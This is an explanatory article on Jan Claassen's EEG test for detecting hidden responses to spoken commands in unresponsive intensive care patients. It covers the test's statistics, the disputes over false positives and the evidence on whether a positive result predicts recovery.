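# Jan Claassen's EEG test for hidden responses to commands in unresponsive intensive care patients

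## Why some patients who cannot move may still understand commands

Patients with cognitive motor dissociation (CMD) do not move when told to, but their brain activity changes in response to the commands. CMD can follow a brain haemorrhage, a head injury or a loss of oxygen to the brain, and a doctor cannot detect it by examining the patient at the bedside. Jan Claassen, a neurologist at Columbia University, leads a group that looks for it in intensive care patients with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The group plays patients spoken commands to move a hand, and a machine-learning program searches the EEG for a response. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2019, the group found a response in 16 of 104 unresponsive patients (15%), and those patients recovered more often than the others.

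Here, "unresponsive" means only that a patient makes no observable movement in response to spoken commands. The patient's eyes may be open and may even follow a face across the room.

### The states of consciousness

Neurologists divide consciousness into arousal, which is wakefulness, and content, which is awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, together with thought and feeling (Egawa, Ader and Claassen, *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, 2024). A patient in a coma shows neither, and even vigorous stimulation does not open their eyes. In the vegetative state, which many neurologists now prefer to call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, arousal has returned but there is no outward sign of content. The patient has cycles of sleep and waking, blinks, and startles at noises, all of which the brain can produce without awareness.

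To diagnose a minimally conscious state, an examiner must find definite signs of awareness, though these may be slight and come and go. Neurologists divide the state into "minus" and "plus" forms. Patients in the minus form may fix their gaze on an object, track it, or move a hand towards the source of a pain, but show no sign of understanding words. Patients in the plus form show some sign of language ability, most often by following a command.

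| State | Eyes | What the examiner sees | Response to commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | Closed | No purposeful movement, even to pain | None |
| Vegetative state | Open at times | Reflexes only | None |
| Minimally conscious state minus | Open at times | Tracking, fixation, or localising pain | None |
| Minimally conscious state plus | Open at times | Signs of language | Moves on command, or speaks intelligibly |
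| Locked-in syndrome | Open | Paralysis of limbs and face with the mind preserved | Usually through eye movements |

Patients in a coma, a vegetative state or a minimally conscious state minus can have cognitive motor dissociation (CMD). The term does not apply to patients in a minimally conscious state plus, because they have already shown the examiner evidence of language.

To tell these states apart, researchers use the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised (CRS-R), the standard bedside examination for signs of consciousness. It has six subscales (auditory, visual, motor, oromotor and verbal, communication, arousal), each scored from reflexes at the bottom to deliberate behaviour at the top. The total ranges from 0 to 23, but the diagnosis depends on particular behaviours. For example, tracking a moving mirror rules out the vegetative state, whatever the other scores. To classify a patient as not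 following commands, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, required scores below those given for moving on command (3 on the auditory subscale), picking out a named object (5 on the visual subscale), speaking an intelligible word (3 on the oromotor and verbal subscale) and attempting to answer yes or no (1 on the communication subscale).

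Careful examination matters because the misdiagnosis rate is about 40% when clinicians use no standardised scale, according to Schnakers, Bauer and colleagues in *What names for covert awareness?* (2022). That figure comes largely from patients with long-standing injuries. Examination is even harder in intensive care. A full CRS-R can take 45 minutes, and an examiner has to repeat it several times before drawing a conclusion because patients drift in and out of responsiveness, as Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen note in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* (2019).

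### Why a command counts for so much, and what can hide the response

Doctors cannot measure awareness directly, so they look for behaviour that a reflex could not produce, and giving a command is a convenient way to elicit it. A patient who holds up two fingers when told to has heard the words, understood them, kept them in mind and chosen to act. Opening the eyes is much weaker evidence of awareness. In ordinary practice, doctors therefore use the response to "squeeze my hand" or "wiggle your toes" as a stand-in for consciousness. Forgacs, a neurologist at Weill Cornell Medical College who reviewed the 2019 study, says that the lack of a response in the first days after an injury strongly influences decisions about life support.

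A patient who follows commands is conscious, but one who does not may also be conscious, because following a command takes several steps, ending with movement, and the patient may have failed at any of them. The classic case is locked-in syndrome, which the American neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner described in the 1960s. These patients were fully conscious but paralysed except for their eyes, and their examiners had taken them to be vegetative. They could communicate once someone asked them to blink or look to one side.

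Paralysis leaves hearing and understanding intact, so a test that measures brain activity directly can still detect a response to a command. If the injury has destroyed the patient's ability to understand speech (a form of aphasia), both the bedside examination and the EEG test can miss consciousness, because a conscious patient may not understand "open your hand". Clinicians can partly compensate at the bedside by miming the movement they want, but a recorded voice played through headphones gives no visual cue. Both methods also fail if the patient is deaf or never learned the language of the command.

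Patients in intensive care often receive sedatives that slow or abolish responses, and after a long course the drugs can act and clear unpredictably. Rohaut and colleagues point to an experiment in which people reported conscious experiences from a period when the anaesthetic propofol had made them unresponsive. Delirium is another obstacle. It affects about 30% of patients in intensive care, perhaps half of them in a quiet form that is easy to overlook. A patient with delirium may be conscious but unable to keep attention on a task for more than a few seconds. Pain or a loss of will to act can have the same result.

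### From a tennis game to a diagnosis

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a young woman who met the criteria for the vegetative state after a traumatic brain injury. They scanned her with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her house at others. Imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movement. Imagining her house activated the parahippocampal gyrus, which is active when people find their way around. The researchers could not statistically distinguish her patterns from those of 12 healthy volunteers, and concluded that she was aware.

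Two sets of critics replied that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off the activity automatically, without the patient understanding them. Owen, Coleman and colleagues answered in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and arise in regions that process words. The patient's responses lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until a cue told her to rest, and arose in regions that people use to imagine these activities. The researchers also ran a test that one of the critics had proposed, in which a healthy volunteer heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" with no instruction to imagine anything. The volunteer showed no sustained activity in those regions. One volunteer is weak evidence, and the duration of the patient's responses is stronger support for their argument. The objection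 also applies to Claassen's test, because his two commands differ in wording and a brain might register the difference without following either.

The Psychologist reported a second doubt from Lionel Naccache, a neurologist in Paris, who asked why the woman would make no deliberate movements if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. He also warned against generalising from her to other vegetative patients, most of whom have far more extensive damage. Larger studies soon showed that she was not unique, though such patients were a minority. In one series of 54 patients, five could produce the imagery on request, and one used it to answer yes-or-no questions about his life.

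Davinia Fernández-Espejo and colleagues offered a partial answer to Naccache's question in 2015. They examined another patient who responded only in the scanner and found damage to the fibres between the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the primary motor cortex, which sends the signals for movement. The patient could apparently form the intention to move but could not carry it out. In an editorial on that finding, the Cornell neurologist Nicholas Schiff proposed the name "cognitive motor dissociation". The mechanism is plausible, but there is still little direct evidence for it. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a review of the gaps in the field, Claassen, Kondziella and colleagues could point to very few studies of brain structure in these patients.

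Researchers have used many terms besides Schiff's "cognitive motor dissociation" (CMD). Schnakers and colleagues counted 25 labels in 161 papers, including "covert awareness" and "functional locked-in syndrome". The choice of term affects which patients count as cases. Strictly speaking, covert awareness applies only to patients who show no sign of awareness at the bedside. CMD also includes minimally conscious patients who track a face but don't follow commands at the bedside. Neither term covers patients whose language areas only become active when they hear speech, since a brain can process speech to some degree without awareness. CMD requires brain activity in response to an instruction to do something.

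In nearly all the early cases, the patient had been injured months or years before testing. The first study in intensive care, *Early detection of consciousness in patients with acute severe traumatic brain injury* (Edlow, Chatelle and colleagues, 2017), tested 16 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston with both fMRI and EEG. Eight of the 16 showed no language at the bedside. Four of those eight had CMD, and three of the four had a bedside diagnosis of vegetative state. Patients were asked to imagine squeezing their right hand, a task that produced a measurable response in only about 70 to 75% of healthy volunteers. The study established that CMD exists in the first weeks after an injury, but was too small to show how common it is. Across the whole group, the early responses did not predict outcome at six months.

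### Why Claassen chose EEG

The Boston group had a scanner inside its intensive care unit but still had to wait until each patient was stable enough to move. On average, the scan took place nine days after the injury. Most hospitals would also have to take the patient to another department with a nurse, a doctor and a respiratory technician, and the move could dislodge a breathing tube or catheter. Some patients cannot enter the scanner at all because they have metal implants or depend on machines to keep them alive. Others need sedatives or paralysing drugs to lie still, and sedatives can suppress the response that the doctors are looking for.

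EEG avoids most of these problems. The equipment is cheaper, it can be brought to the bedside, and many units already use it to watch for seizures. Its greatest advantage may be that the test is easy to repeat. A patient who is too drowsy to respond in the morning may do better that afternoon, and if the electrodes are already in place, the team can play the commands again. Edlow, who had led the Boston study and took no part in Claassen's, told KCUR (2019) that a bedside method could spread to intensive care units around the world.

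EEG is difficult to record cleanly in intensive care. Scalp electrodes pick up electrical signals from ventilators, pumps and monitors, as well as from coughs and muscle twitches. Seizures can obscure the signal, surgical wounds limit where the electrodes can go, and staff sometimes have to remove the electrodes for an emergency scan. Many neurologists doubted that anyone could detect a response to a command under these conditions.

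Claassen had spent much of his career working with EEG. Craig (2024) reports in *A Physician's Journey into the Minds of Coma Patients* that he trained in Hamburg, came to Columbia in 1999, and became known partly for showing that some comatose patients have seizures that only EEG can detect. In 2014 he became head of the university hospital's 18-bed neurocritical care unit. That summer he began the study, drawing on Schiff's earlier EEG work in quieter surroundings.

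### Whom the 2019 study describes

The abstract of Claassen's study, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, describes 104 patients in one intensive care unit who had recent brain injuries from various causes and did not respond to spoken commands, though some could track objects or localise pain. Claassen's group enrolled patients consecutively, which means taking everyone who qualifies as they arrive instead of choosing promising cases. This makes the 15% a more informative estimate of how common CMD is than the figures from most other studies. Bodien and colleagues later found CMD in 60 of 241 patients (25%) at six centres, but theirs was a convenience sample. Half of all their participants had been injured nearly eight months or more before, and those with old injuries had survived long enough to reach a specialist laboratory. The rate at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%.

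The group studied consecutive adults who were already undergoing EEG monitoring, according to Currents' *NEWS REVIEW* (2019), so the sample did not cover every unresponsive patient in the unit. Doctors commonly order such monitoring when they suspect seizures, so the 104 patients may differ from unmonitored ones, though it is hard to guess in which direction. None was paralysed, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury*, so the 15% figure is not an estimate for people with locked-in syndrome. Inside Precision Medicine's *Covert Brain Activity Predicts Recovery After Acute Brain Injury* reports that 193 of the 598 patients screened took part in a later study by the same group. The researchers excluded people for reasons including age, other neurological conditions that could confuse the result, and deafness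 from before the injury.

Patients who have lost the ability to understand speech will test negative even if they are conscious. Doctors who recognise the loss can exclude the patient from the study, but nobody can identify it with confidence in someone who gives no response. Some of the 88 patients without a detected response may therefore have been conscious.

The mixture of injuries also limits what a family can conclude from the overall figure. Responses were more common after haemorrhage and trauma than after oxygen deprivation, but the study was too small to establish what a result means for each cause. Claassen and colleagues also found that rates differed by bedside state, with 8% in coma, 7% in the vegetative state and 20% in the minimally conscious state minus. Patients in that last group had already shown some awareness when examined, by following an object or reaching towards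 the source of pain. For them, a response on the EEG was evidence that they might also understand words.

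## How the EEG is recorded and when a result counts as positive

Claassen's test plays recorded commands through headphones to a patient who is already having EEG monitoring. A computer uses the EEG to predict which of two commands the patient has just heard. If its predictions are correct more often than expected by chance, the patient counts as showing activation.

### From a spoken command to a score

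Through the headphones, the patient hears "keep opening and closing your right hand" alternating with "stop opening and closing your right hand", or the same pair of commands for the left hand. A session has six blocks of eight trials, or 48 trials in all, according to Birch (2023) in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, a philosopher's study of how researchers handle errors in such tests. A voice changes the EEG whether or not the listener understands it, so comparing commands with silence might detect only hearing. The "stop" command gives the researchers a comparison with nearly the same words, which removes most of that effect. The equipment also has to mark exactly when each command begins, which Columbia University Irving Medical Center lists among the technical challenges of the test.

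An EEG consists of one voltage trace per electrode, and each trace mixes fast and slow waves. The analysis measures the strength of the waves, called power, in four frequency bands (Forgacs, 2019, *Cognitive-Motor Dissociation in Patients Admitted to ICUs After Acute Brain Injuries*). From slowest to fastest, the bands are delta (below about 4 cycles a second), theta, alpha and beta (up to about 30). When healthy people imagine moving a hand, power at 7 to 30 cycles a second usually drops over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. The power measurement turns each stretch of EEG into a list of numbers labeled "keep" or "stop".

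The classifier that tells the two labels apart is a support vector machine, a standard method that predates today's AI systems. In its linear form, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and places a boundary that separates the two kinds of stretch by as wide a gap as possible. Claassen's group trains a new classifier for each patient instead of applying a general one trained on many people. This suits brain injury because a patient with a damaged motor cortex may respond in an unusual place or at an unusual frequency. But 48 trials are few to learn from, and with so many numbers to combine, a program can nearly always find some formula that separates the examples it has already seen. Researchers therefore have to score the classifier on stretches they held back from training.

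The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier correctly ranks a randomly chosen "keep" stretch and a randomly chosen "stop" stretch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The group counted a result as positive if the AUC was above 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05, which means that a patient who was not responding would score that high less than one time in 20. Any consistent difference between the two commands was enough, even if it didn't look like a healthy person's response.

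### When a patient has several recordings

The patients had a median of two recordings each, and some had many more. Repeating the test gives a drowsy patient another chance to respond, but it also makes a false positive more likely. With eight recordings and no correction for repeated testing, a patient who never responds has a 34% chance of at least one positive result.

Claassen's group corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose a patient has two recordings. The stricter Bonferroni procedure divides 0.05 by two, so a recording counts as positive only if its p-value is 0.025 or lower. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, both recordings count as positive if both p-values are 0.05 or lower. Otherwise, a recording counts only if its p-value is 0.025 or lower. P-values of 0.03 and 0.04 would therefore give two positives under Benjamini–Hochberg and none under Bonferroni. If the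 second p-value were 0.60, neither recording would be positive under either procedure.

Birch objects that Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive recordings that are false, whereas a doctor wants to limit the chance of any false positive for the patient being tested. He argues that after 100 recordings at least one error is very likely even with the correction.

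His point is wrong for a patient who never responds. Every positive from such a patient is false, so the share of positives that are false is 100% if there are any positives and zero if there are none. To keep the average of that share at 5%, the procedure has to keep the chance of any positive at 5%, however many recordings there are. It does so if the recordings are independent or if their scores tend to rise and fall together. His point does apply to patients who respond in some sessions. If a patient responds clearly in 60 recordings out of 100, the procedure accepts p-values up to about 0.03, and the chance that at least one of the other 40 passes is about 70%. This error is less serious because the patient does respond to commands, and the result is wrong only about a particular session.

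The correction matters for the patients with the most inconsistent results. Forgacs points out that the four patients with more than three assessments were positive in only one of eight, two of eight, one of five and two of five. Under the correction, a single positive among eight needs a p-value of about 0.006 or lower, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the one-in-eight rate suggests. Changes in sedation or in the patient's level of consciousness could explain the seven negative results.

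### How many of the 16 were false positives

The group found activation in at least one recording from 16 of the 104 patients, a median of four days after they entered intensive care. It corrected for repeated recordings of the same patient but not for the number of patients, so about one in 20 patients whose brains never responded to the commands would still have tested positive by chance.

The study's supplement acknowledges that, because the group tested 104 patients, probably "five were classified as CMD because of statistical fluctuations". Birch objects that this inference is invalid. One would expect roughly five false positives if none of the patients were responding. If some were, fewer patients could produce false positives, and nobody can calculate the expected number without assuming how many were responding.

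He is right about the logic, but the correction turns out to be small. Let R be the number of patients who were truly responding and s the share of them that the test detected. The 16 positives are then the detected responders plus 5% of everyone else:

16 = sR + 0.05(104 − R)

| Share of responders detected (s) | Patients truly responding (R) | False positives among the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.4 | 4.6 |
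| 70% | 16.6 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 30.9 | 3.7 |

The last row is plausible, since tests in the six-centre study by Bodien and colleagues detected about that share of patients who visibly followed commands. The number of false positives hardly changes from row to row, because in every row most of the 104 patients were not responding, but the number of patients truly responding nearly triples. So the supplement's "five" was slightly too high, and the more serious uncertainty is how many responding patients the test missed.

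These are averages. With an average of 4.6 false positives, the actual number could easily be two or eight, so Forgacs understates the possible number by writing that "up to five" patients may have been false positives. If none of the patients had been responding, the chance of 16 or more positives would have been well under one in a thousand.

The group could have required a much smaller p-value. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease require one below 0.00000005. Birch doubts that a correction across all the patients would make sense here, since one patient's result would then depend on how many others the hospital had tested. He sees the choice of 0.05 as a value judgement by researchers who fear missing a conscious patient more than they fear a false positive. Families may rank those errors differently, and he would rather give them a probability than a yes-or-no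 result.

These calculations assume that a threshold of 0.05 produces false positives 5% of the time. That assumption had caused problems for an earlier EEG test.

### The dispute over Cruse's three patients

In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* that 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state had responded to commands. They asked the patients, and 12 healthy volunteers, to imagine closing the right hand into a fist or wiggling the toes, and used a support vector machine to tell the two imagined movements apart. They gave the instructions in blocks, a run of "hand" trials followed by a run of "toe" trials or the reverse.

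Cruse's group gave its data and software to a rival team, which included Schiff. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013) found two faults in the statistics. One was that Cruse had always tested the classifier on neighbouring blocks, such as the first hand block and the first toe block. An EEG drifts during a session as the patient grows sleepier or tenses a muscle, so neighbouring blocks can differ for reasons unrelated to the task. When Goldfine's team tested the classifier on blocks that were further apart, accuracy fell to chance in one of the three patients and below chance in another.

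The other fault was in the p-values, which Cruse had calculated as if each trial were independent, like a coin toss. In the patients, trials from the same block resembled one another, probably because of muscle activity that came and went, so 100 trials contained much less evidence than 100 independent ones would have. One sign of this was that the classifier scored far below chance on the patients' data more often than it would have by guessing on independent trials.

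Goldfine and colleagues then calculated new p-values by exchanging the labels of whole blocks and checking how often the exchanged labels gave a score at least as high as the true ones did. The healthy volunteers who had been positive remained positive, but only one patient did, with a p-value of 0.0286. That patient's result was no longer significant after correction for the number of people tested. The team also looked directly for the usual fall in power between 7 and 30 cycles a second, and found it in the healthy volunteers but in none of the 16 patients.

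Cruse's group accepted none of this. According to Birch, it feared that such "conservative corrections" would make the test miss more patients who were responding. The reanalysis does have a weakness of this kind. The remaining patient had completed so few blocks that the method could not give a p-value below 0.0286. Correcting for even two patients requires a lone positive to reach 0.025, so this patient could not have passed alone, however clear the response. Goldfine's team told the *Lancet*'s reviewers that it was trying to show only that Cruse had not produced convincing evidence of the signals, not that they were absent. On that narrower claim, Goldfine's team has the stronger argument.

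Claassen's design avoids some of the problem because his "keep" and "stop" commands alternate, so a slow drift should affect both about equally. Cruse's hand and toe trials, in contrast, came in separate runs. Muscle activity and changes in arousal can still make neighbouring trials alike, and researchers can measure whether they push the error rate above 5%.

### Running the analysis on patients who heard no commands

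Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, measured how often published analyses give false positives. They took existing EEGs from patients who had heard no commands, marked them as if commands had played on schedule, and ran the analyses, so any positive result was false. Claassen's group had made its code public, so Gorenshtein's team could use it directly.

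It gave a positive result for 6.9% of patients in a first set and 3.4% in a second set of new patients. These rates are on either side of 5%, and using them in the equation above would make between two and seven of the 16 positives false. The agreement is reassuring, but most of the EEGs came from people who were awake or normally asleep. Few looked like EEGs from intensive care, where muscle activity and electrical interference are worse.

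Three of the other nine tests for command-following did much worse. One was a test that Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011 and used again in their reanalysis to look for the fall in power. It gave positive results for 23.3% of patients because the calculation treated several overlapping estimates from one command as independent, the same kind of mistake that Goldfine's team had found in Cruse's work. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the rate in new patients fell to 0.8%. This flaw does not strengthen the case for Cruse's three patients, since the test found none of them positive even though it gives too many positives.

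Cruse's 2011 analysis classified about 2% of new recordings as positive, four times the rate its threshold implies. At 2%, one would still expect only 0.3 false positives among 16 patients. Cruse reported three positive patients, which counts somewhat in his favour. I give this less weight than the faults Goldfine found in those three patients' recordings, because the 2% comes from other people's EEGs.

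In 2026 du Bois and colleagues published a newer, more automated procedure for deciding which patients should begin training with a brain–computer interface. For each patient it searches many classifier settings and many moments after the command, and keeps the best score. The best of many scores is high even when the classifier is only guessing. Gorenshtein and colleagues built a version of the procedure, and it classified 22.2% of patients as positive without any commands. The rate fell to 2.3% when they also required a positive result to exceed the scores from shuffled labels, a check that du Bois's paper reports separately.

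They also built a second version from the text of the paper alone, and it classified 96% of recordings as positive. Most of the difference came from whether they held back whole blocks or randomly picked trials from training, a choice the paper does not specify. When trials are picked at random, the classifier trains on close neighbours of the trials it is tested on. Holding back whole blocks lowered the rate to 42.5%, and fixing the settings in advance brought it to 14%.

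Detecting responses in healthy volunteers would not have exposed these errors. Goldfine's uncorrected test found responses in all 51 volunteers who imagined movements, and du Bois's found them in 41. With the labels shuffled, so that there was nothing to find, the tests still gave positive results for 14 and 15 of the 51, respectively.

### Artefacts and movements too small to see

EEGs recorded without commands can't reveal false positives caused by the commands, such as a brain's automatic response to the difference in wording. To check for these, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, included healthy people who heard the commands but were told not to follow them. Any positive result in that group would come from hearing the commands without following them.

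Claassen warned in 2019 that a badly designed test could mistake interference from outside the brain for activation. Most interference makes a real response harder to find, as when a ventilator hums through both commands and adds noise to the EEG. Interference can produce a false positive only if it differs between "keep" and "stop", for example if a patient tenses the jaw or scalp more after one command than after the other. Filters cannot fully remove muscle signals, because they are strong at the scalp and overlap with the beta band.

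If the patient tenses those muscles because of the command, the patient has understood and is trying to obey, and the examiner has missed a small movement. The result is then not a false positive, and the family would be right to think that the patient was responding, but "cognitive motor dissociation" would be the wrong name.

Such movements may be common. For *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025), Cheng, Swarna and colleagues filmed 37 patients who had arrived in a coma at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York State. Their program, SeeMe, tracks pores on the face and can detect movements of about 0.2 millimetres. Through headphones, the patients heard "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" and "show me a smile", ten times each. The program counted a video as positive if the relevant part of the face moved in at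 least three of the ten trials. It detected eye movements in 30 of 36 patients, while doctors detected them in 25, and it detected them an average of 4.1 days earlier than the doctors did. Breathing tubes hid the mouth in many patients, but the program detected mouth movements in 16 of the 17 whose mouths were visible.

It is less clear that these patients were obeying the commands. People can open their eyes at the sound of a voice without understanding it, so Cheng and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the command from the movement. It was right 81% of the time for the eyes, 47% for the smile and 37% for the tongue, the last barely above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three commands. The team also divided the data at random between training and testing, which may have put trials from the same patient in both sets and inflated all three figures.

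The mouth results would be the more persuasive sign of understanding, but only seven patients had results that could be compared with the bedside examination. In those seven, SeeMe detected mouth movements about eight days before examiners saw the patient follow a command. Cheng's team suggests also recording the muscles' electrical activity. Adding that to Claassen's test would show whether a patient with a positive EEG had also begun to move.

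## What a positive or negative result says about recovery

Half of the patients with activation in the 2019 study (8 of 16) could follow commands before they left hospital, against 23 of the 88 without activation (26%). Those eight typically began following commands six days after their first positive EEG, according to Forgacs. A year after the injury, Claassen's group scored patients on the Glasgow Outcome Scale–Extended (GOS-E), which runs from 1 (dead) to 8 (good recovery). Seven of the 16 patients with activation (44%) scored 4 or higher, against 12 of 84 without (14%), according to the abstract reproduced by PCOM Library. The other four patients without activation had no 12-month score.

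A patient who scores 4 has made a modest recovery. They can be left alone for eight hours, but a 4 still counts as severe disability on the scale, and good recovery begins at 7.

### Turning the outcomes into a forecast

| EEG result | GOS-E 4 or more | GOS-E below 4 | Share recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| No activation | 12 | 72 | 14% |
| All patients | 19 | 81 | 19% |

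Without a test result, a patient like those in the study had a 19% chance of reaching level 4. The chance was 44% after a positive result and 14% after a negative one. Of the 19 patients who reached that level, 12 had tested negative.

Patients with activation were about three times as likely to recover as those without (44% against 14%). The study's headline figure of 4.6 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of these percentages. The odds of recovery were 7 to 9 with activation and 12 to 72 without, and dividing the first by the second gives roughly 4.6.

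A doctor can also apply the result to a patient whose starting chance of recovery is not 19%. In these data, a positive result multiplies the odds of recovery by about 3.3 and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.7. A starting chance of 50% rises to 77% after a positive result and falls to 42% after a negative one. A starting chance of 5% rises to 15% or falls to 4%. These calculations overstate the effect of the test if the doctor's starting estimate already draws on something correlated with activation, such as the cause of the injury.

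These numbers depend on only seven recoveries among patients with activation. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.2 to 17.1, and the interval for the 44% recovery rate runs from about 20% to 70%. If two of the seven were false positives and were counted with the patients without activation, the odds ratio would fall to 2.9, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 9.8. The data would then be consistent with activation making no difference.

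If the two false positives had instead been among the nine who did not recover, the odds ratio would rise to 6.2. False positives are more likely to be in that group, because patients who were not really responding should recover about as often as those who tested negative. If between four and five of the 16 were false positives, as the test's error rate implies, about 56% of the true responders recovered. But nobody can tell a family whether their relative's positive result is true or false, so 44% is still the right figure to give them.

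### The 2022 study and how much of it was new

Activation might predict recovery only because it is more common in patients who would have done well anyway. In the six-centre study by Bodien and colleagues, EEG or fMRI detected CMD in 36% of unresponsive patients with traumatic injuries but in 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, usually in a cardiac arrest. Patients with CMD were also younger, and both youth and a traumatic cause favour recovery.

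Claassen's group studied this in a larger sample in *Cognitive-motor dissociation and time to functional recovery* (Egbebike, Shen and colleagues, 2022), following 193 unresponsive patients who entered the Columbia unit between July 2014 and September 2021. They built a statistical model on 100 patients (the derivation cohort) and checked its predictions on the other 93 (the validation cohort). The EEG test detected CMD in 27 of the 193 (14%). Within a year, 41% of those 27 reached a GOS-E of 4 or more, compared with 10% of the other 166, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 17 patients, so most of those who recovered had again tested negative.

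The researchers analysed how long each patient took to recover. After allowing for the other factors, they found a hazard ratio of 5.6 for CMD (95% interval 2.5 to 12.5). At any point in the year, among patients who had not yet recovered, those with CMD were recovering at 5.6 times the rate of otherwise similar patients without it. The hazard ratio was 4.4 for traumatic brain injury or a subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering), and 2.2 for a score of 8 or more on the Glasgow Coma Scale at admission, which indicates a less severe injury.

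Deaths complicate such an analysis. When doctors withdrew life support, Egbebike and colleagues censored the patient, using the record up to that day and treating the rest as unknown. This is fairer than counting the patient as a failure to recover, but it assumes that the patient would have done as well as similar patients who stayed on treatment, and doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients they expect to do worst. Egbebike and colleagues also treated death as a competing risk in their model, because someone who has died cannot recover later. The simple comparison of 41% with 10% makes neither adjustment and counts everyone who died, for whatever reason, as not recovering.

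The data do not settle whether CMD predicts recovery better than every other established factor the group examined, including age and the cause of injury. Claassen says it does in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's press release, *Hidden Consciousness Detected with EEG Predicts Recovery of Unresponsive Patients*. However, the interval for trauma or subdural haematoma runs from 1.4 to 14.0 and contains the whole interval for CMD. The ratio for younger age is given as 1.0, but such ratios usually apply to each year of age. If this one does, it could be 1.04 before rounding, which would amount to 3.2 over 30 years. The press release is also wrong to describe the 41% as having "made a full recovery", since the threshold was a GOS-E of 4.

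Speed of recovery may matter to families as much as the final level. Most patients with CMD began to improve by three months, while the others who recovered took much longer. Among patients who went home or to a rehabilitation centre, those with CMD had better GOS-E scores at three months (odds ratio 4.5, interval 2.0 to 33.6). That comparison leaves out everyone who died in hospital or went to a nursing home, so it covers only patients who already had better prospects.

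The 2022 study is weaker as a replication than its size suggests, because the derivation cohort almost certainly consists of the 2019 patients. Enrolment began in the same summer as the earlier study, and the cohort has 100 members, exactly the number with 12-month outcomes in 2019. If so, one can subtract the old results from the new totals:

| Patients | Recovered with activation | Recovered without activation |
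|---|---|---|
| 2019 study | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| Added by 2022 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 5 of 82 (6%) |
| All 193 | 11 of 27 (41%) | 17 of 166 (10%) |

Among the new patients alone, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 100. So the association held up in people who were not part of the original finding, though only four of the patients who had activation and recovered were new.

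### Results from outside Columbia

Claassen said in *Acute Brain Injury* (2019), an interview with the website MedicalResearch.com, that other centres needed to repeat the work in a larger sample. Forgacs called independent replication "paramount" before hospitals adopt the test. Claassen may also have a financial interest in the answer, since he is a minority shareholder in iCE Neurosystems, a brain-monitoring company.

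In the earlier Boston study by Edlow and colleagues, responses did not predict the GOS-E at six months, and the individual cases show that a single result is weak evidence of how a patient will recover. Of the four patients with CMD, one died after doctors withheld life support, two reached level 3 and one reached level 5. A 19-year-old woman in a coma, who showed no response to speech, music or instructions to imagine a movement, reached level 7. All 14 survivors had recovered beyond the confused state that often follows a coma, so there was little difference in outcome to predict. The study was also a poor test of EEG in particular, because fMRI detected all four cases of CMD. Four patients still showed no language at the time of their EEG, and none of them responded on it.

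In a later, larger study at the same hospital, *Acute biomarkers of consciousness are associated with recovery* (2025), Bodien, Fecchio and colleagues followed 45 patients with severe traumatic injuries for six months. They asked patients to imagine opening and closing the right hand and compared their brain activity with rest. Among patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, EEG was positive in 6 of 34 and fMRI in 8 of 24. Neither result predicted disability at six months. Following commands at the bedside did predict it, and adding EEG or fMRI results did not improve the prediction.

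This is the most serious evidence against the forecast, but the deaths in the study and its small size weaken it. Only five patients with a positive EEG or fMRI were alive at six months. All ten deaths, including three in patients with CMD, followed the withdrawal of life support. The study was also too small to detect a difference reliably. If the true recovery rates in Boston had been the 44% and 14% that Claassen found, a simple comparison of 6 positive patients with 28 negative ones would have reached statistical significance only about 30% of the time. The same deaths may have made the bedside examination look more accurate than it is, because the ten patients who died had all failed to follow commands when examined, and doctors use that failure in deciding whether to stop treatment.

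Zarifkar, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, replaced EEG with a method that shines light through the skull to measure the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The team, in Copenhagen, told patients to stick out their tongue for 15 seconds and then rest for 15, with 24 repetitions. They detected a response in 8 of 23 patients in a coma or vegetative state. Those eight had higher odds of following commands within a week, but the odds ratio of 3.1 had an interval of 0.7 to 15.8 (p = 0.14), which is compatible with no effect or with one three times as large as Claassen's. The researchers discarded recordings from 14 of the 50 patients they enrolled, and a week is too short to judge long-term independence.

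In *Recovery in cognitive motor dissociation after severe brain injury*, Jöhr, Halimi and colleagues (2020) followed 141 patients in a Lausanne rehabilitation unit and placed 105 of them in a "potential clinical CMD" group. They identified this group by examining patients' movements at the bedside, so the results cannot confirm a forecast based on EEG.

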